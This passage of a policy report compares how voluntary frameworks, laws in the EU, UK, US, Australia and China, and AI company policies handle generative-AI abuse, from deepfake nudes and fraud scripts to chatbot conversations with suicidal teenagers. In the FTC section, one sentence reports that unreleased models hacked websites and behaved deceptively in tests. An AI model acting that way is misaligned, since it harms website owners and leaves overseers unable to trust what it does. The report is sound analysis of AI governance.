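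NIST's profile gives less attention to the case of a suicidal teenager. NIST observes that people disclose mental health problems to chatbots and react badly to unhelpful answers, and it suggests involving users in tests that include crisis situations. Such tests might reveal that a chatbot never refers users to a crisis line, but NIST doesn't ask the deployer to add that referral.

### How the wording on reporting and appeal changes

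More detailed guidance is not always stronger. On user reporting and appeal, NIST's framework is more specific than the OECD's principles, but the profile meant to put the framework into practice uses weaker wording than the framework itself.

The OECD principle concerns information that allows people to challenge an output, but it does not specify where they would send the challenge or who would answer it. NIST's framework is clearer. One subcategory, which NIST reprints in the profile, calls for processes through which "end users and impacted communities" can "report problems and appeal system outcomes". That wording includes the classmate's parents, who may never have used the image generator. The subcategory counts only as a mention because it names no responsible party, but a company that took it seriously would need both a reporting channel and an appeals process.

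The profile lists five suggested actions under that subcategory:

- assess how generated content affects different social groups
- study how users perceive generated content and information about its origin
- evaluate biases and stereotypes
- contribute to training materials
- collect structured feedback about content provenance, for example through focus groups

The last action includes checking whether people know that feedback channels exist. None of the five actions involves deciding appeals or creating a channel for reporting harmful pictures.

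Another subcategory includes "appeal and override" in plans for monitoring a system after release, but none of its seven suggested actions mentions appeals. The actions include sentiment analysis, dataset changes and work with outside researchers. One is to ensure that staff who monitor reported issues can escalate them promptly, which would help the parents if they had found somewhere to report the picture.

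In the profile's best wording on the subject, NIST asks organisations to set policies for user feedback with "thorough instructions and any mechanisms for recourse", and to evaluate content that users report as problematic. The word "any" weakens the first request, because a company with no mechanism for recourse has nothing to include. If a chatbot company suspended a crime novelist's account, she could not point to a clear recommendation in the profile that the company hear her appeal.

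This is probably because the public working group behind NIST's profile concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. NIST says that the suggested actions mainly address those subjects, which explains why actions under a heading about complaints repeatedly concern provenance. NIST also tells organisations to keep applying the original framework, so the broader call for appeals still stands, but a team that used only the profile as its checklist would probably miss that call.

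The first draft of AI 800-1 included a practice on protections for internal reporting of misuse. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute extended the practice to the public and added formal processes to "adjudicate concerns" in a timely fashion. The parents could reasonably expect an answer under that wording. The novelist gains little, because the practice covers reports of misuse, not complaints about the company's own enforcement.

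The Partnership on AI makes feedback channels for direct users a baseline practice but only recommends gathering input from other affected people, such as the parents. A separate baseline practice calls for secure channels through which "external stakeholders" can report safety incidents. A parent could use such a channel, provided the company treated one fake picture as a safety incident.

The playbook has the most specific wording. Smith and colleagues describe a social media platform whose image generator lets people put real faces onto explicit pictures. The platform's automated reporting system often fails to recognise the results as violations, and the victims can't get the pictures removed. They recommend human moderators, a way for users to flag content and add evidence, and a formal appeals process where users can supply more context. They cite research that found people prefer human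 review even when it takes longer. Their advice covers the parents and, more or less, the novelist, but it doesn't set a deadline for a decision.

### Whether the guidance neglects deployers

Shahi and Conner (2024), of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, criticised the first draft of AI 800-1 for concentrating on the companies that first develop a model. The draft described the roles of others in the supply chain as important but outside its focus. Shahi and Conner considered this a serious omission because much of the use and commercial growth of generative AI comes through other companies' products, which reach the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another.

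Shahi and Conner's main example is reporting harmful answers. A person who gets one from ChatGPT can report it to OpenAI, which developed the model and runs the product. Someone who got one from Snapchat's My AI, which used OpenAI's technology, could report it only to Snapchat. If the deployer was itself breaking the developer's rules, it had no incentive to pass the complaint on, and the developer might never learn of a problem that only it could fix in the model. Shahi and Conner wanted developers to require a direct reporting line in every product built on their models.

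Shahi and Conner also proposed that each of the draft's seven objectives include specific recommendations for third parties. Developers would have to investigate how other companies used their models, cut off access where necessary, and publish figures on their enforcement against deployers and users. They argued that without such requirements, a developer could ignore what happened in other companies' products and later claim that it hadn't known.

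There is a reasonable case for starting with developers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute argues that developers know most about a model's design and capabilities, and that early safeguards can reduce risk in every product built on the model. If a developer removes known CSAM from its training data, hundreds of small app companies do not each have to compensate for it. But developers often lack information about the people using those apps. When the thirty accounts asking for bank scripts all belong to one app, the developer may see only requests from a single business customer, while the deployer can see the accounts and the payment card they share.

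The second draft partly addressed the criticism. After comments from more than 70 experts, the institute added a section on eight groups, including cloud providers, model hosts, deployers, app stores and users. In its announcement of the draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST nevertheless confirms that developers "remain the main audience". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the wider guidance.

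The new section's single paragraph for deployers tells them to start from the information the developer provides and to pay particular attention to the objectives on safeguards and monitoring. Developers should tell deployers how to manage misuse and ask the channels that distribute their models to watch for it. The draft includes neither the proposed third-party recommendations for each objective nor the enforcement figures. It says users "can report" flaws to companies across the supply chain, but it does not require developers to insist on a direct reporting line in other companies' products, so a user of Snapchat's My AI, for example, would still depend largely on Snapchat to forward a complaint.

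The criticism applies less well to the other documents. The NIST profile links its action on content filters to deployment, operation and third parties. But NIST lets each organisation decide which actions apply to it, so a developer and a deployer could each decide that the filter was the other's job. The Partnership on AI tells model providers to document safe uses for the companies that build on their models. The playbook is for people who build or use models, but an engineer at a deployer may have little power over a model that another company trained.

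### General process rules or detailed requirements

The argument about deployers reflects a broader disagreement over how specific guidance should be. Shahi and Conner wanted future versions of AI 800-1 to set "exact requirements" for companies' plans to manage misuse, and thought that many safeguards should be universal. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, by contrast, set fixed objectives but presented the practices under them as examples. It expected that other practices might work as well and that new ones would appear.

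The main argument for general rules is that they last longer. An instruction to prevent a model from producing sexual images of children needs no update when the technology changes, whereas detailed advice can date quickly. Smith and colleagues list a manual filter that blocks queries containing certain words as one of two accepted ways to design refusals, but admit that users can get around both. Requiring such a filter would have preserved the method that led Midjourney to block the word "cervix". The parameter threshold in AI 800-1 can also date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to make small models more capable.

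General rules also fit more kinds of product. A bank's customer service chatbot and an image generator need different filters, and an open-weight developer can't suspend users who run the model on their own computers. The Partnership on AI varies its list to account for such differences. For openly released models, it replaces enforced terms and content filtering with a licence that prohibits harmful uses, safety features that are hard to remove, and monitoring of public feedback. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which addressed the first draft, the Center for Data Innovation similarly asked the institute to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, as with chatbots.

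The drawback is that companies with very different practices can all follow the same rule. "User feedback mechanisms" could mean a public form with trained staff who answer within a day, or a thumbs-down button whose results nobody reads. The company with the button has little reason to improve it, and outsiders have no agreed standard to judge it by. The Center for AI Policy asked for another kind of precision in the second draft, namely risk thresholds.

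The argument that guidance should avoid specifics so that it lasts is strongest for technical methods. It makes sense not to prescribe a particular classifier or watermark, because a better one may appear within months. The argument is much less convincing for duties such as accepting reports from people without an account, having a person review an appeal, or publishing the number of suspended users. A public form for reporting fake nude pictures would have been as useful in 2022 as in 2026. Guidance could specify these duties and let companies choose their own tools.

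The U.S. AI Safety Institute already lets an organisation depart from a practice in AI 800-1 by documenting its alternative and explaining why it works at least as well. Applied to reporting and appeal, this would let a small research group use a monitored email address while a chatbot company with millions of users ran a staffed review team. Both would have to justify their choice. But the institute allows companies to keep this documentation internal, so the parents and the novelist might never see the explanation.

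## What binding rules require

Laws decide some matters that voluntary guidance leaves to companies, but each law usually covers only one kind of harm. In December 2026, a company that sells an image generator in the EU must have safeguards against fake nude pictures, and one that runs a companion chatbot in California must have a plan for users who talk about suicide. Neither law requires the company to look for fraud rings. China's standard for generative AI services covers more of the ten practices than any other rule discussed here, and it is the only one that sets pass marks.

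### The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes

The EU's AI Act has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. Two of them, manipulating people and exploiting their age or disability, could apply to a chatbot that pushes a teenager towards self-harm. But a regulator would have to show that the system distorted the teenager's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The prohibitions don't require chatbots to refer users to a crisis line.

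The AI Act's original list of banned practices did not include sexual deepfakes. The European Union added them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new bans began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

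The AI Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

A provider, roughly what this report calls a developer, breaks the ban if it sells a system meant for such material, like a "nudify" app. It also breaks the ban if it sells a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such pictures and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. Recital 12 of the amending regulation gives examples of safeguards: cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, restricting usage, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints.

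Those examples correspond to five of the ten practices, but the recital isn't binding and only says that safeguards "could include" them. The test is whether the measures match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material, or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company whose other measures met that test could do without a complaints form. The European Union also allows measures to vary by product. A provider that runs its system through a website might track and report misuse, while the corrections expected of an open-weight developer depend on how it released the model.

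The ban clearly covers a realistic nude picture of a classmate but not a swimsuit picture, because it excludes partly nude depictions that leave intimate parts covered. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use, so the Act probably does not apply at all to a student who makes the picture at home, which leaves the case to national criminal law.

On 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but operators whose whole business is illegal have little reason to comply until someone forces them to.

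### Marking and general-purpose models in the EU

EU law requires labelling more plainly than any other content safety practice. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems new to the market had to comply from 2 August 2026, and older ones by 2 December. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

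AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time applied only to marking, not to the duties to tell people that they are talking to an AI system or to disclose deepfakes. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission has also drafted guidelines on these duties.

Marking can help with the classmate's picture, but it doesn't protect the bank customer, because any mark in the scam script is lost when the fraudster reads it over the phone.

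The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power most chatbots. Under the scope provision in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Developers have had to document their models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

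The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a developer signs. The code requires every signatory with such a model to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sexual imagery, fraud and self-harm are not among the four, although a developer may identify them as further risks.

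The code's requirements for data screening are similarly light. Developers use its documentation form to describe any methods they have for detecting CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery in training data, but a developer with no such methods could apparently leave the answer blank. The code is stricter about incidents. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a person's death must report this to the EU's AI Office within ten days. That deadline could apply if the suicidal teenager died and the developer found out.

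### Testing models for illegal images

The most direct way to test whether an image generator can produce CSAM is to prompt it for some, but if the model generates any, the test has created illegal material. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that developers in the UK could be criminally liable even if they made the images only for safety testing. As a result, according to a UK government policy paper, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

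A developer can test indirectly by checking separately whether its model produces adult nudity and whether it produces realistic children, then inferring that a model capable of both might combine them. But this test doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop a determined user from getting the combination.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in spring 2026, lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. A minister's letter to the House of Lords, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), extended the plan from CSAM to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. A developer can't rely on the defence until ministers have made the regulations and authorised that developer, so a small company without authorisation would be in the same legal position as before.

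The same Act makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised to create CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The UK government's factsheet on the child abuse measures, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence targets offenders who fine-tune models for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers. Anyone possessing such a model for testing would also need the new defence. In August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence for England and Wales as "Prospective", meaning it had not yet taken effect.

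Recital 13 of the EU's Digital Omnibus says that the ban on CSAM generators should not prevent red teaming to check compliance, where national law recognises a defence for people who act with legal authority. This removes an obstacle in the AI Act but doesn't change the criminal law of the 27 member states, so a developer in a country without such a defence would still risk prosecution. US federal law has long offered no general defence for companies that generate CSAM to test a model, although it requires online services that come across apparent CSAM to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse.

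### How far platform law reaches chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the UK's Online Safety Act impose many of the duties that voluntary AI guidance lacks, including handling complaints and appeals and publishing figures. Legislators designed both laws for services that carry other people's content. Whether a chatbot counts as such a service depends on what else it does.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content.

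The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but its effect on ordinary chats is uncertain. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. They also point out that, for the search function, OpenAI must undergo independent audits, publish transparency reports and give researchers access to data. OpenAI must consider risks to minors and to mental well-being, so its assessment could in principle include the teenager's conversation.

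The DSA's rules on handling notices of illegal content apply to hosting services, and its rules on appeals apply to online platforms. A search engine is neither, so designation as one doesn't entitle the parents to a reporting form or the novelist to a review of her suspension, unless the chat function or another feature also counts as hosting. The position changes when a model is built into a social network. The Commission has said that large models could fall under the DSA if companies integrate them into a service it has already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*.

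The UK has a similar gap. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that this includes chatbots that search the web or let users share the chatbot's output. A chatbot that only answers one person in private may not be covered. Where the Act applies, its rules on complaints are unusually good. Services must let "affected persons", who would include the classmate, report illegal content even if they don't use the service.

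The Crime and Policing Act partly closes the gap. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) describes three changes: an offence of making or supplying nudification tools, an offence of supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and a power for ministers to extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content. That power creates no duties until ministers use it. The Act also makes companies criminally liable for crimes that senior managers commit within their authority. In *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Clyde & Co expects this to push companies towards better monitoring and reporting.

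Australia avoids much of this difficulty by naming generative AI in its rules. The rules are based on what a product can generate, so it matters little whether the product resembles a search engine. Under industry standards in force since December 2024, providers of generators at high risk of producing CSAM or pro-terrorist material must test their models for that risk and reduce it. Platforms that distribute models also have duties. Industry codes that took full effect in March 2026 cover companion chatbots as well. They require services to keep sexual content and encouragement of self-harm away from children, and riskier services must check users' ages. Fines can reach A$49.5 million.

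### The United States

The main federal law on intimate imagery, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, platforms that carry user content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

The 48-hour limit is more precise than anything in the voluntary guidance on complaints, but the duty applies after publication and mainly to the platforms where people publish. The classmate can have the picture removed if the student posts it on a social network, but she has nothing to request under the Act if the student keeps it on a phone. The Act also doesn't require the image generator to prevent more such pictures.

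State laws on companion chatbots address the third running case. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Operators must publish the protocol, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

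New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. NIST's profile covered only testing how a chatbot handles a crisis, whereas these two laws require the referral. Neither law regulates what happens after the referral, so an operator could show a hotline number and let the conversation continue.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI statute because it has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology they involve. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their products' effects on children. The FTC was gathering information for a study.

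The demands of October 2026 are more serious because they can precede a lawsuit. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had also received demands.

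The FTC's request for marketing materials alongside safeguards shows how consumer law could support content safety. If a company advertises that it bans abusive accounts but doesn't, the claim may be deceptive. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force, but it can also reward vague ones, since a company that promised nothing about appeals can't be faulted for breaking a promise about them. The FTC can challenge "unfair" practices without a broken promise, but it has to show substantial harm to consumers. The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so abuse by users may be a small part of it. The FTC has not announced any findings.

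### China's thresholds

China has gone furthest in quantifying content safety. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a February 2024 technical document, also in the AGORA archive. It lists 31 risks under five headings: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failures in sensitive services such as medical advice.

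A catalogue entry classifies the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) as "recommended". But according to the standard's introduction, it supports filing and registration, and binding measures from 2023 require services that can shape public opinion to file with the authorities. Following the standard is therefore close to a condition of entering the market for a public chatbot.

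| What the provider or assessor checks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Each data source, by random sample before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, at least 4,000 items per medium checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, at least 10% of the total checked by software | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 terms, updated weekly |
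| Test questions designed to bring out harmful content | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Model's answers to 1,000 of those questions, judged by people, and to 1,000 judged by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| At least 300 questions the model should refuse, from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions the model should answer, from a bank of 500 or more | No more than 5% refused |

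The main requirements include the 5% limit, the filtering of all training data and the 90% pass rate. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods for assessment. A provider first samples a website or dataset and rejects it if too much of its content is unacceptable, then samples again after collection and filters what remains. It tests the trained model separately. The 90% pass rate applies to the model's raw output, so a provider may still catch some of the failures with a filter.

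Western guidance would improve if it adopted two features of this scheme, the pair of refusal tests and a result that outsiders can check. A chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on the first test but fail the second, so a developer can't pass by blocking every question that contains a sensitive word. An auditor has little to measure in an instruction like "Implement content filters", but can score a sample of 1,000 answers against a pass mark.

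Percentage limits don't suit the worst material, though. A collection of 100 million images could pass the software check with two million unacceptable ones. That rate may be tolerable for mildly offensive text, but not for CSAM. The standard doesn't list CSAM as a separate risk or mention hash matching. It doesn't list fraud either, so the scam script would have to fall under a category like "false and harmful information".

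The standard requires service providers to detect illegal input, announce that they will suspend users who repeatedly enter it, employ staff to monitor the service, and accept complaints from users and the public within a set time limit. It doesn't provide for an appeal against a suspension. It requires training and exams for people who label data, but not counselling or limits on exposure.

CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly. The thresholds are evidence of what the state expects of Chinese chatbots, whose actual behavior may differ.

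### The censorship objection

The serious objection to using this standard as a model is that its safety measures also enforce political censorship. The first heading in its list of risks covers both terrorism and pornography and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the "national image" and undermining "social stability". Keyword lists, classifiers and rules for suspending users work the same way on all of them. A user who repeatedly asks about a banned political movement could lose access under the same rule that stops someone who repeatedly asks for bomb instructions.

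The keyword requirements also favour the state's concerns. The list must have at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks under "socialist core values" and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. It needs none for violations of individual rights, which include misusing a person's likeness and harming someone's health. The classmate's picture and the teenager's conversation fall into this category, unless the picture counts as pornography.

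The refusal tests offer little protection for political discussion. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs and history, but the test counts only refusals, so a chatbot can pass by repeating the official position. A separate clause calls for providers to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception".

Sampling and pass marks are not repressive in themselves. A regulator elsewhere could use them with a short list of crimes defined by statute, published test results and appeals to an independent body. Those limits matter because once a company has built a system that screens every question and suspends users who keep asking prohibited ones, it can add a political category just by changing the list.

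### The rules scored on the ten practices

The grades below use the same scoring rule as before, so "asked for" can mean a duty that covers only one harm or one class of company. The AI Act column includes the amending regulation but not the voluntary code, and the DSA column includes duties that apply only to platforms or to the largest services. Australia's duties vary too much between classes of service to fit in one column. The FTC's general powers do not require any of the practices. Data screening is a firm requirement only in China. No rule in the table requires companies to protect reviewers' welfare.

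| Practice | EU AI Act | DSA | UK Online Safety Act | Take It Down Act | California SB 243 | China's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written content policy | Mentioned: acceptable use policies in model documentation | Asked for: clear terms | Asked for: clear terms | Absent | Asked for: suicide protocol | Asked for: rules on illegal input |
| Training-data screening | Mentioned: "data cleaning" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Asked for: 5% limit and filtering |
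| Adversarial testing for abuse | Asked for: models with systemic risk | Mentioned: testing algorithms | Absent | Absent | Absent | Asked for: test questions |
| Input and output filtering | Mentioned: "filtering mechanisms" | Mentioned: content moderation | Asked for: preventing exposure to the worst illegal content | Absent | Asked for: self-harm, and sexual images for minors | Asked for: keywords or classifiers |
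| Labelling of generated content | Asked for: machine-readable marks | Mentioned: marking deepfakes | Absent | Absent | Asked for: notice that the chatbot is AI | Asked for: under national labelling rules |
| Account-level detection and enforcement | Mentioned: "abuse detection mechanisms" | Asked for: suspending repeat offenders | Asked for: blocking users where proportionate | Absent | Absent | Asked for: suspending repeat offenders |
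| User reporting and appeal | Reporting mentioned. Appeal absent | Both asked for | Both asked for | Reporting asked for: removal in 48 hours. Appeal absent | Absent | Reporting asked for. Appeal absent |
| Referral and signal sharing | Asked for: serious incidents | Asked for: threats to life | Asked for: child abuse content | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Transparency reporting | Absent | Asked for | Asked for: designated larger services | Absent | Asked for: crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Absent |
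| Reviewer welfare | Absent | Mentioned: reports on support for moderators | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

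## What companies' own frameworks and developer guides say

Large AI companies prohibit much the same abuses, and most describe how they detect and punish abusive users. They require much less of the businesses that build products on their models. Companies divide their rules among several kinds of document with different purposes, so a single document rarely covers them all.

### Four kinds of document, and a fifth

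Responsible-AI principles state a company's general aims. Microsoft, for example, has six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Like the early public guidelines, these principles are little help to a reviewer deciding whether a swimsuit picture is acceptable.

Acceptable use policies are contracts, so the company can cut off a customer who breaks them. Guides and toolkits are usually advisory and help outside developers build safe products. Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit explains how to write a content policy and test a model against it, and Meta offers Llama Guard, a free safety classifier. Frontier safety frameworks deal only with catastrophic risks.

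The scam script shows how much the scope of company guidance varies. Microsoft's principle of "reliability and safety" is so broad that it could cover the script and almost anything else. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, explicitly ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". A toolkit might help a bank filter its own chatbot. A frontier safety framework would normally not cover the script, because ordinary fraud is not a catastrophe.

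Some companies now publish a fifth kind of document, which *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) calls a model behaviour policy. Unlike an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for the user, it sets rules for the model. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

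### How the Model Spec works

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules are at the top, and nobody can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the app developer's instructions, the user's requests, and finally guidelines that the model can drop when the context calls for it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the safety rule takes precedence. If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, the model can follow the request because the default against abuse has lower authority.

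OpenAI sets "red-line principles" for every use of its models, including that nobody should use them to create child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It makes further promises only for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, including that people should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow these promises too, but doesn't require them to.

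OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, who could include a classmate outside the conversation.

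The revision changed content safety less than the new headings suggest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions basically the same. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Examples like these wouldn't help with a harder case such as the scam script.

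The part most relevant to the suicidal teenager is OpenAI's set of principles for users under 18. OpenAI tells the model to put teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and to encourage offline support from people and trusted resources. Compared with a ban on describing suicide methods, these principles more directly address a long, friendly conversation in which the model never points the teenager to help.

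The Model Spec leaves out most of the ten practices on purpose. OpenAI says it describes "the model, not the entire product", and that monitoring and enforcement are separate layers. The spec is also a target that the models don't always meet. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. OpenAI's reasons, given in March, include that training can lag behind the text and can't cover every situation that arises in real use.

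### Six companies on the ten practices

Companies spread their rules across many documents, so the grades in the table below are based on several documents for each company. OpenAI's grades are based mainly on its 2026 policies and moderation page. Anthropic's come from its usage policy of September 2025, its transparency pages and the reports it publishes with new models. Google's come from its prohibited use policy of December 2024, the toolkit and its general terms. Microsoft's come from the code of conduct for its AI services and its documentation on abuse monitoring. Meta's come only from the 2025 documents for Llama 4, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's come from its terms of use and safety documentation from 2025.

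A practice counts as "asked for" here if a company requires or advises others to follow it, or says publicly that it follows the practice itself. The five American companies also signed up to Thorn's child-safety principles in April 2024, and that commitment determined their grades for data screening.

| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
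| Written content policy | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for |
| Training-data screening | Asked for: child abuse material | Asked for: child abuse material | Asked for: child abuse material | Asked for: child abuse material | Asked for: child abuse material | Asked for: pornography, violence and hate |
| Adversarial testing for abuse | Asked for: red teaming before release | Asked for: red teaming before release | Asked for: advice to developers | Asked for: customers must test their products | Asked for: advice to developers | Asked for: red teaming |
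| Input and output filtering | Asked for: classifiers and blocklists | Asked for: classifiers | Asked for: advice to developers | Asked for: customers must limit inputs and outputs | Asked for: advice to use Llama Guard or similar | Asked for: keyword list and review by a model |
| Labelling of generated content | Asked for: origin records in images | Asked for: chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Asked for: watermarking | Asked for: disclosure to users | Asked for: no passing off output as human | Asked for: labels on output |
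| Account-level detection and enforcement | Asked for: limits and bans | Asked for: limits and bans | Asked for: monitoring of developers' use | Asked for: monitoring, also by customers | Absent | Asked for: warnings, limits and bans |
| User reporting and appeal | Both asked for | Both asked for | Reporting asked for, from Android apps. Appeal asked for, in general terms | Reporting asked for, from customers. Appeal mentioned | Reporting asked for. Appeal absent | Reporting asked for |
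| Referral and signal sharing | Asked for: reports of child abuse | Asked for: reports of child abuse | Asked for: reports of child abuse | Asked for: reports of child abuse | Absent | Mentioned: reports to authorities |
| Transparency reporting | Mentioned: figures on some kinds of abuse | Asked for: banned accounts and appeals | Mentioned: reports on models | Mentioned: yearly report on responsible AI | Absent | Absent |
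| Reviewer welfare | Absent | Asked for: standards for contract workers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

These grades are higher than those of most public frameworks, partly because companies are describing their own operations and have an incentive to mention what they do. The grades also don't reflect who does the work, which differs by company. OpenAI mostly describes its own monitoring, while Microsoft requires its customers to test, filter and collect complaints. Google and Meta mostly give developers optional advice.

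Transparency reporting and reviewer welfare have the weakest coverage, as they did in the public guidance. Meta's omissions are partly excusable, since nobody can suspend a user who runs Llama on a private computer. DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, and in a September 2025 paper on its R1 model it advised others running the model to add a similar filtering system, though anyone who downloads the model can ignore that advice.

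The most detailed public account of reporting and appeals in the table is OpenAI's. The English text of its transparency and content moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), describes the use of classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and human reviewers. OpenAI accepts "external notices" as well as user reports, so the classmate's parents should be able to report the picture without an account. It also tells people, "as appropriate", whether their report led to action.

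The crime novelist can appeal through a form, and OpenAI promises to reverse its decision if she succeeds. But the company says only that it "may" tell her the reasons for a suspension, and it sets no deadline for answering appeals. People in the UK, Australia and Brazil have further ways to appeal under local law, which suggests that regulation has had some influence on the company's procedures.

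### Acceptable use policies in 2024

Klyman made the fullest comparison of acceptable use policies, covering 30 developers as of April 2024, 12 of which had openly released the weights of their main model. He read each policy line by line, listed every prohibited use, and checked all the policies against the combined list of 127. He counted a policy as covering a use only if its wording was nearly identical to the entry on the list.

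The policies most often prohibited misinformation and harassment, with 26 of the 30 explicitly banning each. Twenty-one named harm to children, including CSAM, although all 30 banned illegal content in general. Klyman still found it revealing that more companies named misinformation than harm to children, and suggested that some were responding more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability.

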